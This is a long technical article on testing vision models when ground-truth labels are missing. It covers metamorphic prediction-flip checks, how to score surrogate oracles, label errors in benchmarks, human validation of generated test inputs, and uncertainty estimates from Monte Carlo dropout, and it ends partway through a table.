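# Testing vision models without ground-truth labels: prediction flips, uncertainty and clustering as surrogate oracles

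## What is a test oracle, and why do vision models often lack one?

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a system's output for a test input is correct. William Howden introduced the term in software testing in 1978. Finding an oracle is known as the oracle problem, and it is often harder than finding inputs. A program can generate a million test cases overnight, but most of them are of little use until somebody knows the correct outputs. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker considered programs whose output is not simple to check. She suggested writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the two programs' outputs.

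*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveyed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four groups. A specified oracle checks the output against a formal specification. A derived oracle uses information from another source, such as an earlier version of the program or a metamorphic relation (a rule for how the correct output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way). An implicit oracle catches behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Where none of these is available, a person judges the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of oracles built on large language models, still uses this scheme as its point of comparison.

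The survey also defines two ways an oracle can fail. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right, and let D be a real oracle. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle therefore misses some wrong predictions, and an incomplete one raises false alarms on some correct ones. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. In work on images, "ground truth" means the answer that testers take as correct, usually a human label or a value from a simulator, rather than an infallible oracle like G.

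A vision model, here a neural network that names or locates what an image shows, often works on images that nobody has labelled. A surrogate oracle is a score or rule that stands in for the test oracle without using the ground truth of the image under test. Researchers have tried checking whether the prediction changes when they transform the image, measuring the model's uncertainty, and examining how images cluster in the model's internal representation.

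### Labels in place of a specification

Someone testing tax software can check it against the tax code, but there is no comparable specification for a pedestrian detector. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes this problem in examining whether machine learning fits the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that developers can fully specify what each software component should do. Following earlier work, the paper argues that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because "pedestrian" is a human category, and people can define such categories only partly by rules and need examples for the rest.

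Attempts to define a pedestrian show why such a rule is hard to write. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". Read literally, that excludes anyone in a wheelchair, and the white paper considers "person" as a replacement that is closer to the intent. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) defines a pedestrian more formally, through legs, arms, torso and head. But the tester then has the same problem defining a leg, because the input is still an array of pixel values.

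Some partial rules exist. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall. A tester can use this rule to reject any taller "pedestrian" without needing a label, but it doesn't help determine whether a six-foot shape is a person or a signpost.

So examples take the place of a specification. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that this is odd to a software engineer. In ordinary software, someone independent of the program's author can supply the oracle before or after the code is written, but in supervised learning the labelled data must exist first, because the model learns from it, and the same dataset then supplies the test. As long as developers stay inside that dataset, "one could argue there is no oracle problem", but the problem returns when they use images from outside it.

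### What the models put out, and what counts as wrong

A classifier assigns one class to a whole image. Its last layer produces a number $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that $p_i$ is the softmax confidence. This value has the form of a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

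A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. It can miss an object, invent one, misname one or put the box in the wrong place, so "the prediction is wrong" already needs a convention. A segmentation model goes further and assigns a class to every pixel. The usual measure there is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class c,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

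where $TP_c$ counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, $FP_c$ those it gives to the class by mistake, and $FN_c$ those it should have given to the class and did not. Averaging over the classes gives mIoU, between 0 and 1. Suppose a rock covers 100 pixels, and the model marks 100 pixels as rock, 80 of them rightly. The IoU for rock is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 0.67. Whether that is a failure depends on a cut-off that somebody has to choose, and a surrogate can look better or worse depending on the choice.

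Before its last layer, a network represents an image as a long list of numbers called the feature vector. Images that the network treats as similar have vectors that lie close together, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on dry roads in daylight is used in snow at dusk. Shift tends to cause errors, and the shifted images tend to lack labels.

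### Where the labels run out

In the simplest case, a camera in the field produces images faster than people can label them. Labelling time depends heavily on the task. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) cites an average of 4.1 seconds to label a whole image in the MS COCO dataset, against 10.1 minutes to label its pixels, nearly 150 times as long. Street scenes take even longer. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports more than an hour and a half per finely labelled image, including checks, so a test set of 1,000 such images would take about 1,500 hours.

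*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), a case study with the carmaker Hyundai, estimated labelling costs from public price lists because Hyundai's own costs are confidential. With five to ten segments per image, three workers per image and 24 frames per second, labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 US dollars. Those prices are old, and tools have since improved. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports a saving of about one third when the segmentation models SAM and SAM 2 fill in the frames between hand-labelled ones. This works for training data but is less suitable for testing, because the ground truth for the filled-in frames is another model's output.

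Even simulators, which render the scene themselves, often don't output the ground truth a tester needs. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, Attaoui and Pastore (2025) reviewed the available simulators and found that they typically supply ground truth only for the task their developers had in mind. PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids, cannot directly output segmentation labels. SurRender outputs depth and slope maps but no segmentation labels. The driving simulators CARLA and AirSim lack slope and heat maps. The missing outputs could in principle be added, but Attaoui and Pastore consider this too expensive for most companies that build the networks, some of which are small start-ups.

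Images made by generative models do come with a label, the class named in the prompt, but that label may be wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used a search algorithm to alter generated images step by step until a classifier stopped predicting the intended class. Each such image would normally count as a classifier failure. Two people then checked each image, and the study kept the cases where they agreed on whether the image belonged to the task. Among the valid images from a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into a picture), people still saw the intended class in 86–93% of the pizzas but only 49–56% of the teddy bears, depending on how large the alterations were. The expected label was therefore no longer right for about half of the teddy-bear "failures", so the classifier's disagreement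 with it was not evidence of an error. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and newer ones may preserve the intended class better.

More recent methods still depend on an oracle. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) starts from random noise instead of a labelled image and defines a failure as oracle(X′) ≠ φ(X′), where X′ is the generated image and φ the model under test. Running the model once gives φ(X′), but finding oracle(X′) still requires a way to determine the correct output for the generated image.

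### Judging, ranking and estimating

People want a surrogate oracle for at least three jobs, and a surrogate that does one of them well can be poor at another.

Judging a single prediction means deciding immediately whether to accept the model's output for one image, as a vehicle must when it decides whether to trust its own detector. The decision requires a threshold on the surrogate's score, and every miss and every false alarm has consequences.

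A tester with 10,000 unlabelled images and money to label 500 needs a ranking that puts the errors near the top, whatever the exact scores. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) belongs to a large literature on this task, known as test input prioritization. People still label every image they inspect, so prioritization reduces the human oracle's work but does not replace it. The tester must also decide when to stop. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping when the estimated rate of new faults falls below c/v, the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. If a label costs 1 dollar and a fault is worth 20, the tester stops once fewer than one label in twenty is likely to reveal a fault. Across several datasets and ranking methods, this rule found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget, missing the faults that were ranked low.

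Estimating a model's accuracy over a set of images means producing one number, without judging whether the model is right about any particular image. Missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in that number, but they can't when each image is judged individually. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also distinguishes estimation from ranking, and treats selecting images for retraining as a separate task.

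### Scoring a surrogate against held-back labels

To find out how good a surrogate is, testers go back to images that do have labels. They hide the labels from the surrogate, let it flag or pass each prediction, and then compare. Take 1,000 images on which the model makes 50 errors, and a surrogate that catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct predictions:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
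|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct predictions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All predictions | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the surrogate flags, 40/50 or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags, 95/950 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are actually wrong, 40/135 or about 30%. Precision is low even though the other two rates sound respectable, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one.

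Precision thus depends on the model under test as much as on the surrogate. If the two rates stay the same but the model makes 200 errors, the surrogate raises 160 real alarms and 80 false ones, and precision is 67%. With only 10 errors, precision drops to about 7%. Testers therefore spend a larger share of their time on false alarms as the model improves, and a precision figure means little without the model's error rate.

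Whether 30% is good depends on how the surrogate is used. It is quite useful for ranking images for inspection, since a tester who inspects the 135 flagged images finds 40 errors, while 135 images picked at random would contain about seven. If each alarm halted a vehicle, the false alarms would be hard to tolerate. The share of images flagged, 13.5%, also overestimates the true error rate of 5%, though a tester who knows the surrogate's detection and false-alarm rates can correct for that.

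Most surrogates produce a graded score, so the values in the table depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a prediction. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the surrogate in the table could output only "flag" or "pass", its AUROC would be (1 + 0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.85. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, this value would be the same whether the model made 10 errors or 200. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing surrogates but a poor guide to how many alarms will be real.

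All of these numbers come from the labelled images. Applying them to unlabelled images assumes the surrogate behaves the same way on both, and distribution shift can break that assumption.

### Errors in the ground truth

The held-back labels can be wrong too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled from scratch the 50,000 validation images of the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the most widely reported benchmark in image classification. They found about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class at all. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. Some mistakes are obvious, like a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others were harder to identify. The team found that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical, after tracing the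 photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Wrong labels distort the counts of both misses and false alarms. If the model is right and the label is wrong, a surrogate that accepts the prediction is recorded as missing an error. If all ten misses in the table above were of this kind, the true detection rate would be 100%. If the model has learned to repeat a wrong label, a justified alarm is counted as a false one.

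Wrong labels do the most damage among apparent errors, the predictions that matter most for testing. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the new annotations to examine the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in a group get "wrong". Excluding images whose annotators were unsure, 61% of these have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% across the whole set. These rates depend on who does the relabelling. An earlier effort puts the overall share at 15.7%, and the two efforts agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Guo counts just 0.8% of labels as wrong, based on about 50 human votes per image. Bad labels therefore have little effect on a surrogate's score on CIFAR-10, but the same score on ImageNet is less trustworthy.

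## What does it show when a prediction changes with the image?

A tester without labels can still compare a model's predictions with one another. Suppose a classifier calls a photograph "bus" and a slightly brighter copy "truck". Brightening a picture does not turn a bus into a truck, so at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the tester knows this without knowing what the photograph shows. Such a change is a prediction flip. (Some papers also say "flipping" for reflecting an image left to right. "Mirroring" avoids the confusion.)

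Comparisons of this kind belong to metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen proposed in the 1990s as a way to derive new test cases from old ones. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, break it into four steps. For images they look like this:

1. Choose a source image, which needs no label.
2. Transform it to get a follow-up image, the copy.
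3. Run the model on both.
4. Check whether the two outputs satisfy the metamorphic relation.

Let f be the model, T the transformation and U the change that T should cause in the correct output. The relation is then

$$f(T(x)) = U(f(x))$$

Adding slight noise to a photograph should not change its class, so U does nothing. This is called invariance. Mirroring a street scene should also mirror its segmentation mask, so U mirrors the mask. This is called equivariance. Both relations are necessary conditions for correctness. A model that is always right satisfies them wherever they are valid, but a model can also satisfy them and be wrong.

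Testers should first run the same unaltered image twice, because some models give different outputs for identical inputs. Without this check, a tester would blame the transformation for the difference. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) includes the check as an "identity" rule in MET-Pose, its framework for testing systems that locate body joints in pictures.

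### Comparing classes, boxes, masks and angles

To check an invariance relation on a classifier, the tester only has to compare the two predicted classes. The tester can also compare confidence, since a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 may deserve a look even if the class stays the same, but this requires choosing a cut-off.

For a detector, the tester must first match the boxes from the two runs. To do this, the tester moves the original boxes to where the transformation should have put them. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box that runs from pixel 100 to pixel 300 should run from 700 to 900 after mirroring. The tester then pairs the moved boxes one to one with the boxes from the second run, accepting a pair if the classes agree and the boxes overlap enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. A moved box left unpaired counts as an object that disappeared, and an unpaired box from the second run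 counts as an object that appeared. Low-confidence boxes appear and disappear easily, so it makes sense to limit the comparison. Weissl and colleagues consider only the five most confident detections, because a detector can produce thousands per image and averaging over all of them would hide any single change.

For segmentation, the tester transforms the first mask and computes the mIoU between it and the second mask. Suppose the first mask, once mirrored, marks 100 pixels as rock, the second marks 90, and they share 80. The IoU for rock is 80/(100 + 90 − 80), or 0.73. The formula is symmetric, so either mask can serve as the reference. With rotation or cropping, some pixels leave the frame, so the comparison should cover only the area visible in both images.

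Steering angles and joint positions almost never match exactly, so these checks need a tolerance. If positive angles mean right, mirroring the road should turn an angle of +5° into −5°. Duran and colleagues compare joint positions by dividing the distance between expected and actual position by a length on the body, such as the width of the shoulders, and then taking the median over all joints. One wild joint therefore doesn't decide the result. (After mirroring, a left wrist looks like a right wrist, so the names of the joints may have to swap as well.)

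*Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), a paper on robot vision, sorts deviations in confidence and location into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only the moderate and large ones as violations. The boundaries are for experts who know the application to set, and a safety-critical application may need stricter ones. The number of violations a study reports therefore depends partly on how much deviation it tolerates.

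### What a flip proves

Take an invariance relation that really holds, so that the original and the copy have the same correct class. If the model is right on both, its two answers are equal. A flip therefore means that it is wrong on at least one. Averaged over a set of images, this gives

$$F \le e_0 + e_1$$

where F is the flip rate, $e_0$ the error rate on the originals and $e_1$ the error rate on the copies. A flip rate of 12% means that the two error rates add up to at least 12%, so their mean is at least 6%. Nobody needed a label to find this out.

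The bound would still hold if all 12% were on the copies and the model made no errors on the originals. To conclude anything about the originals, the tester has to assume a limit on how much harder the copies are. If the error rate on the copies is at most δ higher than on the originals, then F ≤ 2$e_0$ + δ, and so $e_0$ ≥ (F − δ)/2. For mirroring, δ may be close to zero, in which case a flip rate of 12% implies an error rate of about 6% or more on the originals. For heavy fog, δ could be large, and the flip rate may then imply nothing about the originals.

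There is also no upper limit. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never flips, and on ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time. An invented example with 1,000 images shows what happens in less extreme cases:

| Original | Copy | Flip? | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 860 |
| wrong | right | yes | 30 |
| right | wrong | yes | 40 |
| wrong | wrong, with a different answer | yes | 10 |
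| wrong | wrong, with the same answer | no | 60 |

The model is wrong on 100 originals and 110 copies, an average error of 10.5%. Its prediction flips on 80 images, so the bound guarantees only that the average error is at least 4%. The flip test detects 40 of the 100 errors on the originals and misses the 60 where the model makes the same mistake on the copy. The other 40 flips are false alarms about the originals, because the model got the original right and the copy wrong.

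Similar bounds hold for other outputs. In the steering example, let the model's error be a on the original and b on the mirrored copy. The correct angles cancel, so the two outputs add up to a + b, and at least one error is half the size of that sum or larger. If the model outputs +5° and −1°, the sum is 4°, so at least one output is off by 2° or more. For masks, 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the disagreement between two masks is at most the sum of their distances from the true mask. The two rock masks have an IoU of 0.73 with each other, so at least one has an IoU of 0.865 or less with the true mask.

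In the steering example, the test catches a car that always steers 2° too far to the right, because the angles for each image and its mirror image add up to 4°. It always misses a car that turns only half as sharply as it should, because the errors on the two images cancel out.

Unchanged mistakes occur in real systems too. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, illustrate their method with three photographs and six copies at different brightness. The classifier ResNet-50 got one of the three originals and two of the six copies right, while five of its six predictions on the copies matched those on the originals. So at least three of the four wrong answers on the copies repeated a mistake made on the original. Three photographs are only an illustration. The rule in MET-Pose has the same gap, because the relation holds if the system finds nobody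 in the original and nobody in the copy. Duran and colleagues point out that finding nobody is a fault in their two datasets, where every picture contains a person, but their rules do not flag it.

A transformation can only expose errors that depend on what it changes. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, it will probably give a cow on a beach the same wrong label after mirroring, since the sand is still there. Many models are also trained on mirrored copies, which pushes them to give both versions the same label, right or wrong. A low flip rate under mirroring is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate. Estimating accuracy from a flip rate requires further assumptions or some labelled images.

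### Transformations that change the right answer

All of this assumes that the relation is valid. Sometimes it isn't, and a model that changes its answer may be right both times. A 6 turned upside down is a 9. Mirrored text is no longer the same text, and a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right". Mirroring an image of a two-way road in a country that drives on the right puts the traffic on the left, and the correct steering angle may then not be the exact opposite of the original one.

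If a share v of the copies has a correct answer that breaks the relation, the bound becomes

$$F \le e_0 + e_1 + v$$

With 12% flips and 3% invalid copies, the guaranteed minimum average error falls from 6% to 4.5%. If 12% of the copies are invalid, it falls to zero. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for systems that search for similar pictures. A transformation that destroys the category of the image produces failures that can't be blamed on the model, while one that barely changes the image produces trivial tests.

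How strongly an image can be transformed before the answer changes depends partly on human perception. Hu and colleagues tried to measure this limit with about 2,000 participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. The study used eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast, and five people judged each picture. To compare these effects, the team put them on a common scale of visual change, from 0 for no visible loss of quality up to 1. They then looked for the point at which people's answers began to differ significantly more often from the answers given for the originals.

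For ImageNet pictures, that limit was 0.91 with frost, 0.48 with random colour changes and 0.28 with altered contrast. For the small pictures of CIFAR-10, it was 0.61 with frost. A limit therefore applies to one task and one kind of image, and the team warns against using it for others.

Hu and colleagues require a model to keep its predictions as often within the tolerated range of image changes as it does under the smallest changes. Checking this takes no labels for the test images. ResNet-50 did not meet the requirement for noise, although its estimated loss of stability was only 0.11 percentage points. The test demands 95% confidence that there is no loss at all, and the sampling error was too large to give that confidence. A model can therefore fail because the test could not rule out a small loss of stability.

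The limits are also averages over many pictures. A car that fills the frame stays recognizable under more blur than one on the horizon, so some copies within the limits will still be unreadable. To judge a particular flip, a tester has to look at that pair of images.

### Searching for flips

Researchers first used flip rates as benchmarks. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-P, in which each photograph becomes a short sequence of frames through small changes in, for example, rotation, brightness or blur. The basic measure is how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. The flip rate is this measure divided by the same figure for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The score doesn't use labels, so a classifier that predicts "cat" for every image would get a perfect result. The flip rate is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

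Newer tools search for flips instead of counting them under fixed changes. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, present LATTE, which uses a generative model to encode a starting image as a set of numbers. LATTE moves this code towards the code of an image from another class, then decodes the result into a new image. It counts a flip between the starting image and the new one as a failure. Duan, Dwyer and Yang treat these flips as violations of decision stability, signs that the model is too sensitive, rather than as "definitive semantic errors".

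Duan, Che and Yang (2026) take a similar view in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*. Their tool, BayesWarp, finds the regions of an image that most influence the prediction and alters only those, using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. They define the task as exploring "decision instability" on a limited budget, so the tool searches for many different ways a prediction can change instead of stopping at the first.

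Whether a search finds a flip depends more on the search than on the quality of the model. LATTE's main experiment with single models started from 100 images that each model had classified correctly and made 10,000 variants of each image. On all six models, whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 99%, at least one variant of every starting image changed the prediction. With the same number of attempts, an older tool, SINVAD, flipped only 29–44% of the starting images. Because each model was right on every starting image, treating any flip as a sign that the original prediction was wrong would have given 100 false alarms out of 100.

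The correct label for such a picture is also unclear, because at its largest setting LATTE moves the starting image halfway towards an image of another class. The team measures closeness with DINOv2, a separate vision network, and finds that LATTE's pictures stay nearer to their starting images than those of two rival tools. This is useful for comparing the tools, but it doesn't establish that a person would still give the picture the same label, which would require asking people.

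### Generated failures under human inspection

Human checks test whether a picture is a valid input, meaning that people recognise it as something from the task, and whether it still shows the intended class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people judge the output of five generators on both points. The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues covered pizzas and teddy bears as well as digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, checked whether pictures that changed a classifier's prediction were plausible members of their class, using 25 pictures per setting. The human check of HyNeA, a 2026 generator by Weissl and colleagues, covered ten ImageNet classes.

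| Study | Pictures | Valid or plausible | Intended class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella, range over generators | Handwritten digits | 81–100% | 54–99% of valid |
| | House numbers | 61–96% | 9–79% of valid |
| | ImageNet, pizza only | 60–100% | 83–100% of valid |
| Maryam and colleagues, diffusion model, larger alterations | Handwritten digits | 40% | 34% of valid |
| | House numbers | 23% | 18% of valid |
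| | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 69% of valid |
| Merabishvili and colleagues, range over settings | Handwritten digits | 44–80% | not separate |
| | Clothing | 88–100% | not separate |
| | CIFAR-10 | 52–68% | not separate |
| Weissl and colleagues, HyNeA | ImageNet, ten classes | not separate | 79% of all |

With the larger alterations, Maryam and colleagues' diffusion model produced 95 apparent failures on house numbers. People confirmed 22 as valid, and only 4 of those still showed the intended digit. On CIFAR-10, 37 of 87 apparent failures passed both checks. Reporting the raw counts would have overstated the number of confirmed failures more than twentyfold for house numbers and more than twofold for CIFAR-10.

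An image can also be valid but no longer match its intended label. In Riccio and Tonella's study, 90% of SINVAD's house numbers were judged valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the intended digit. SINVAD had made good pictures of other digits, which the classifier may well have read correctly. DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels of an existing image, kept the label in 99% of the valid handwritten digits and 95% of the valid ImageNet pictures. Its rate was only 50% on house numbers, which are small, blurry and often hard for people to read even without added noise.

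Searching for flips plausibly changes the correct label so often because it moves images toward the model's boundary between two classes. If the model is good, that boundary is close to the one people would draw, so an image that has crossed one has often crossed the other. A larger share of flips would then probably be false alarms as the model improves, much as precision falls when errors become rare. None of these studies tests this directly.

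Automatic filters help with only part of the problem. Riccio and Tonella tested two that accept a picture if it resembles the training data. The filters agreed with people on validity 78% of the time, but on ImageNet they accepted every picture, including those that people rejected. Neither filter checks the label, so a clean picture of the wrong digit passes.

Newer generators appear to be better at preserving the intended class. When people checked HyNeA's pictures, they still saw the intended class in 79% of them, against 46% and 29% for two earlier tools. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from 20 usable responses with only fair agreement between raters, but the difference is large. Even with HyNeA, people did not confirm about one in five of the "failures".

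### Comparing violations with labels

For ordinary transformations, Duran and colleagues compared violations with hand labels. They tested MediaPipe Holistic, a widely used system for locating body joints, on 835 film frames with hand-marked joints. A frame failed the conventional test if the system's output on the original differed from the hand-marked positions by more than a set tolerance. It failed the metamorphic test if any of the transformed copies violated its relation by more than the same tolerance.

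With very strict tolerances, nearly every frame failed both tests. With looser ones, the metamorphic test flagged more frames than the label-based test did. The two sets overlapped, but each contained frames that the other did not. Duran and colleagues conclude that their method finds more failures, which is true if failures on the copies count. The result is weaker evidence that the method finds more errors in the original predictions, because only the originals were labelled and an extra violation may come from a mistake on a copy.

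The number of transformations also affects how many frames are flagged. The full set had 122 settings, and one violation was enough to flag a frame. Even when only the most extreme violation counted, in which the system found a person in one version and nobody in the other, about 83% of the film frames failed at least once. Duran and colleagues say that some settings did not suit the data and inflated the rates, and they also used a smaller set. A second dataset, 55,775 frames of sign language filmed against a plain background, shows how much a few settings can contribute. About two thirds of these frames (36,954) had at least one extreme violation, but 28,752 of those had a violation under only one of the 122 settings. A tester would learn more from the rate for each transformation than from the share of images that fail any of them.

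The bound shows the same effect. With K copies of each image, the share of images with at least one flip can be as high as the error rate on the originals plus the sum of the error rates on the K sets of copies. With 122 sets and a 1% error rate on each, every image could have a flip even if the model made no mistakes on the originals.

### Robots that follow instructions

The largest recent comparison, *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026), tested five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The models controlled two simulated robots in four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object on another. The simulator tracks where everything is, so it can check whether the task succeeded. This check served as the test oracle for comparison.

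The team made five changes to each run. Replacing the verb in the instruction with a synonym, adding an object away from the target or changing the lighting should leave the robot's path almost the same. Moving the target should shift the path by a roughly corresponding amount. Negating the instruction, as in "don't pick the apple", should change the path clearly or keep the robot still, so an unchanged path counts as a violation.

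To compare two paths, Valle and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, both free to vary their speed but not to turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. They tried tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres on 9,320 altered runs, based on 1,864 original runs that the simulator had judged successful. Their counts imply that the simulator's check failed 4,295 of the altered runs and passed the other 5,025. The remaining figures follow from the same counts:

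| Tolerance | Runs with a violation | Failed tasks caught | Successful tasks flagged | Violations that were failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 85% | 70% | 51% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 59% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 33% | 18% | 62% |

The surrogate is not much better than guessing at detecting failed tasks. Of all altered runs, 46% failed, so about 46% of runs flagged at random would be failures, compared with 56% of those flagged at the middle tolerance. Used as a single yes-or-no test at that tolerance, the surrogate would have an AUROC of about 0.60. These figures pool all models, tasks and relations, and the surrogate may do better for some combinations.

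Valle and colleagues see the middle tolerance as the best compromise and regard the two kinds of check as complementary. An expert review gives this view some support. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures, half from each kind of check. The metamorphic violations often involved collisions, jerky movements or needlessly long paths, and a robot can do all of these and still pick up the apple. A violation in a successful run can therefore still reveal a real problem. The counts don't show how many of the 1,991 such violations at the middle tolerance did so.

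The relations missed some failures because a tolerance wide enough to ignore harmless variation in the path also hides the error that decides the task. Picking up an object means lifting it by at least 2 centimetres, and moving one object near another means bringing it within 5 centimetres. A gripper that closes 3 centimetres to the side of an apple can fail completely while its path stays well within 20 centimetres of a successful one.

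The number of violations is a poor measure of how faulty the robots are, because Valle and colleagues set the three tolerances from a preliminary look at the distances, at about the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile. One would therefore expect roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of runs to exceed them, and 77%, 48% and 25% did. The method can still show which changes disrupt the robots' behaviour most, which helps in deciding where to look for faults. At the widest tolerance, adding an irrelevant object produced the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

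The study also started only from runs that the simulator had marked as successful, which excluded cases where a robot failed the original task and then failed the altered one in the same way. Testers in the field, who have no oracle, can't filter the original runs like this, and such a pair of failures would pass any test that expects the path to stay the same.

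## Does a model's uncertainty reveal its mistakes?

A flip test misses any mistake that the model repeats on the transformed copy. Testers can also measure how uncertain the model's output is on the original image, hoping that wrong predictions are less certain than right ones.

The measure that needs the least extra computation is softmax confidence, because a classifier already produces it. Subtracting it from 1 gives an uncertainty score. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that this score separates correct from incorrect predictions much better than chance. It has remained a strong baseline, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

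The best-known weakness of softmax probabilities is overconfidence on unfamiliar images. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class model whose raw output keeps growing outside the range of the training data. Far from that range, where the model has no evidence, the softmax function turns the large output into a probability of 1.

Developers can correct overconfidence by calibrating the model, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration doesn't necessarily make errors easier to find. Suppose a model reports 0.9 for every image and is right on 90% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 10% it got wrong.

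### Running a network with units switched off

Dropout is a training technique. At each training step, the software sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. After training, all units normally stay on, so the same image always produces the same output. In Monte Carlo dropout, the random switching continues:

1. Take one image and a network trained with dropout.
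2. Switch off a random selection of units, run the network and record the class probabilities.
3. Repeat this until there are T results, with a new random selection each time.
4. Average the results to get the prediction, and measure how much they differ to get the uncertainty.

Nobody has to retrain or alter the network. If $p_c^{(t)}$ is the probability of class c on pass t, the mean prediction and its variance are

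$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_c^{(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\right)^2$$

The same formulas work for a numerical output such as a steering angle, except that Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to account for noise in the data.

Classification studies often use entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean prediction:

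$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\left(p^{(t)}\right)$$

What remains is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between passes. Here are three images of either a cat or a dog, with four passes each:

| Probability of "cat" on each pass | Mean | Variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
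|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
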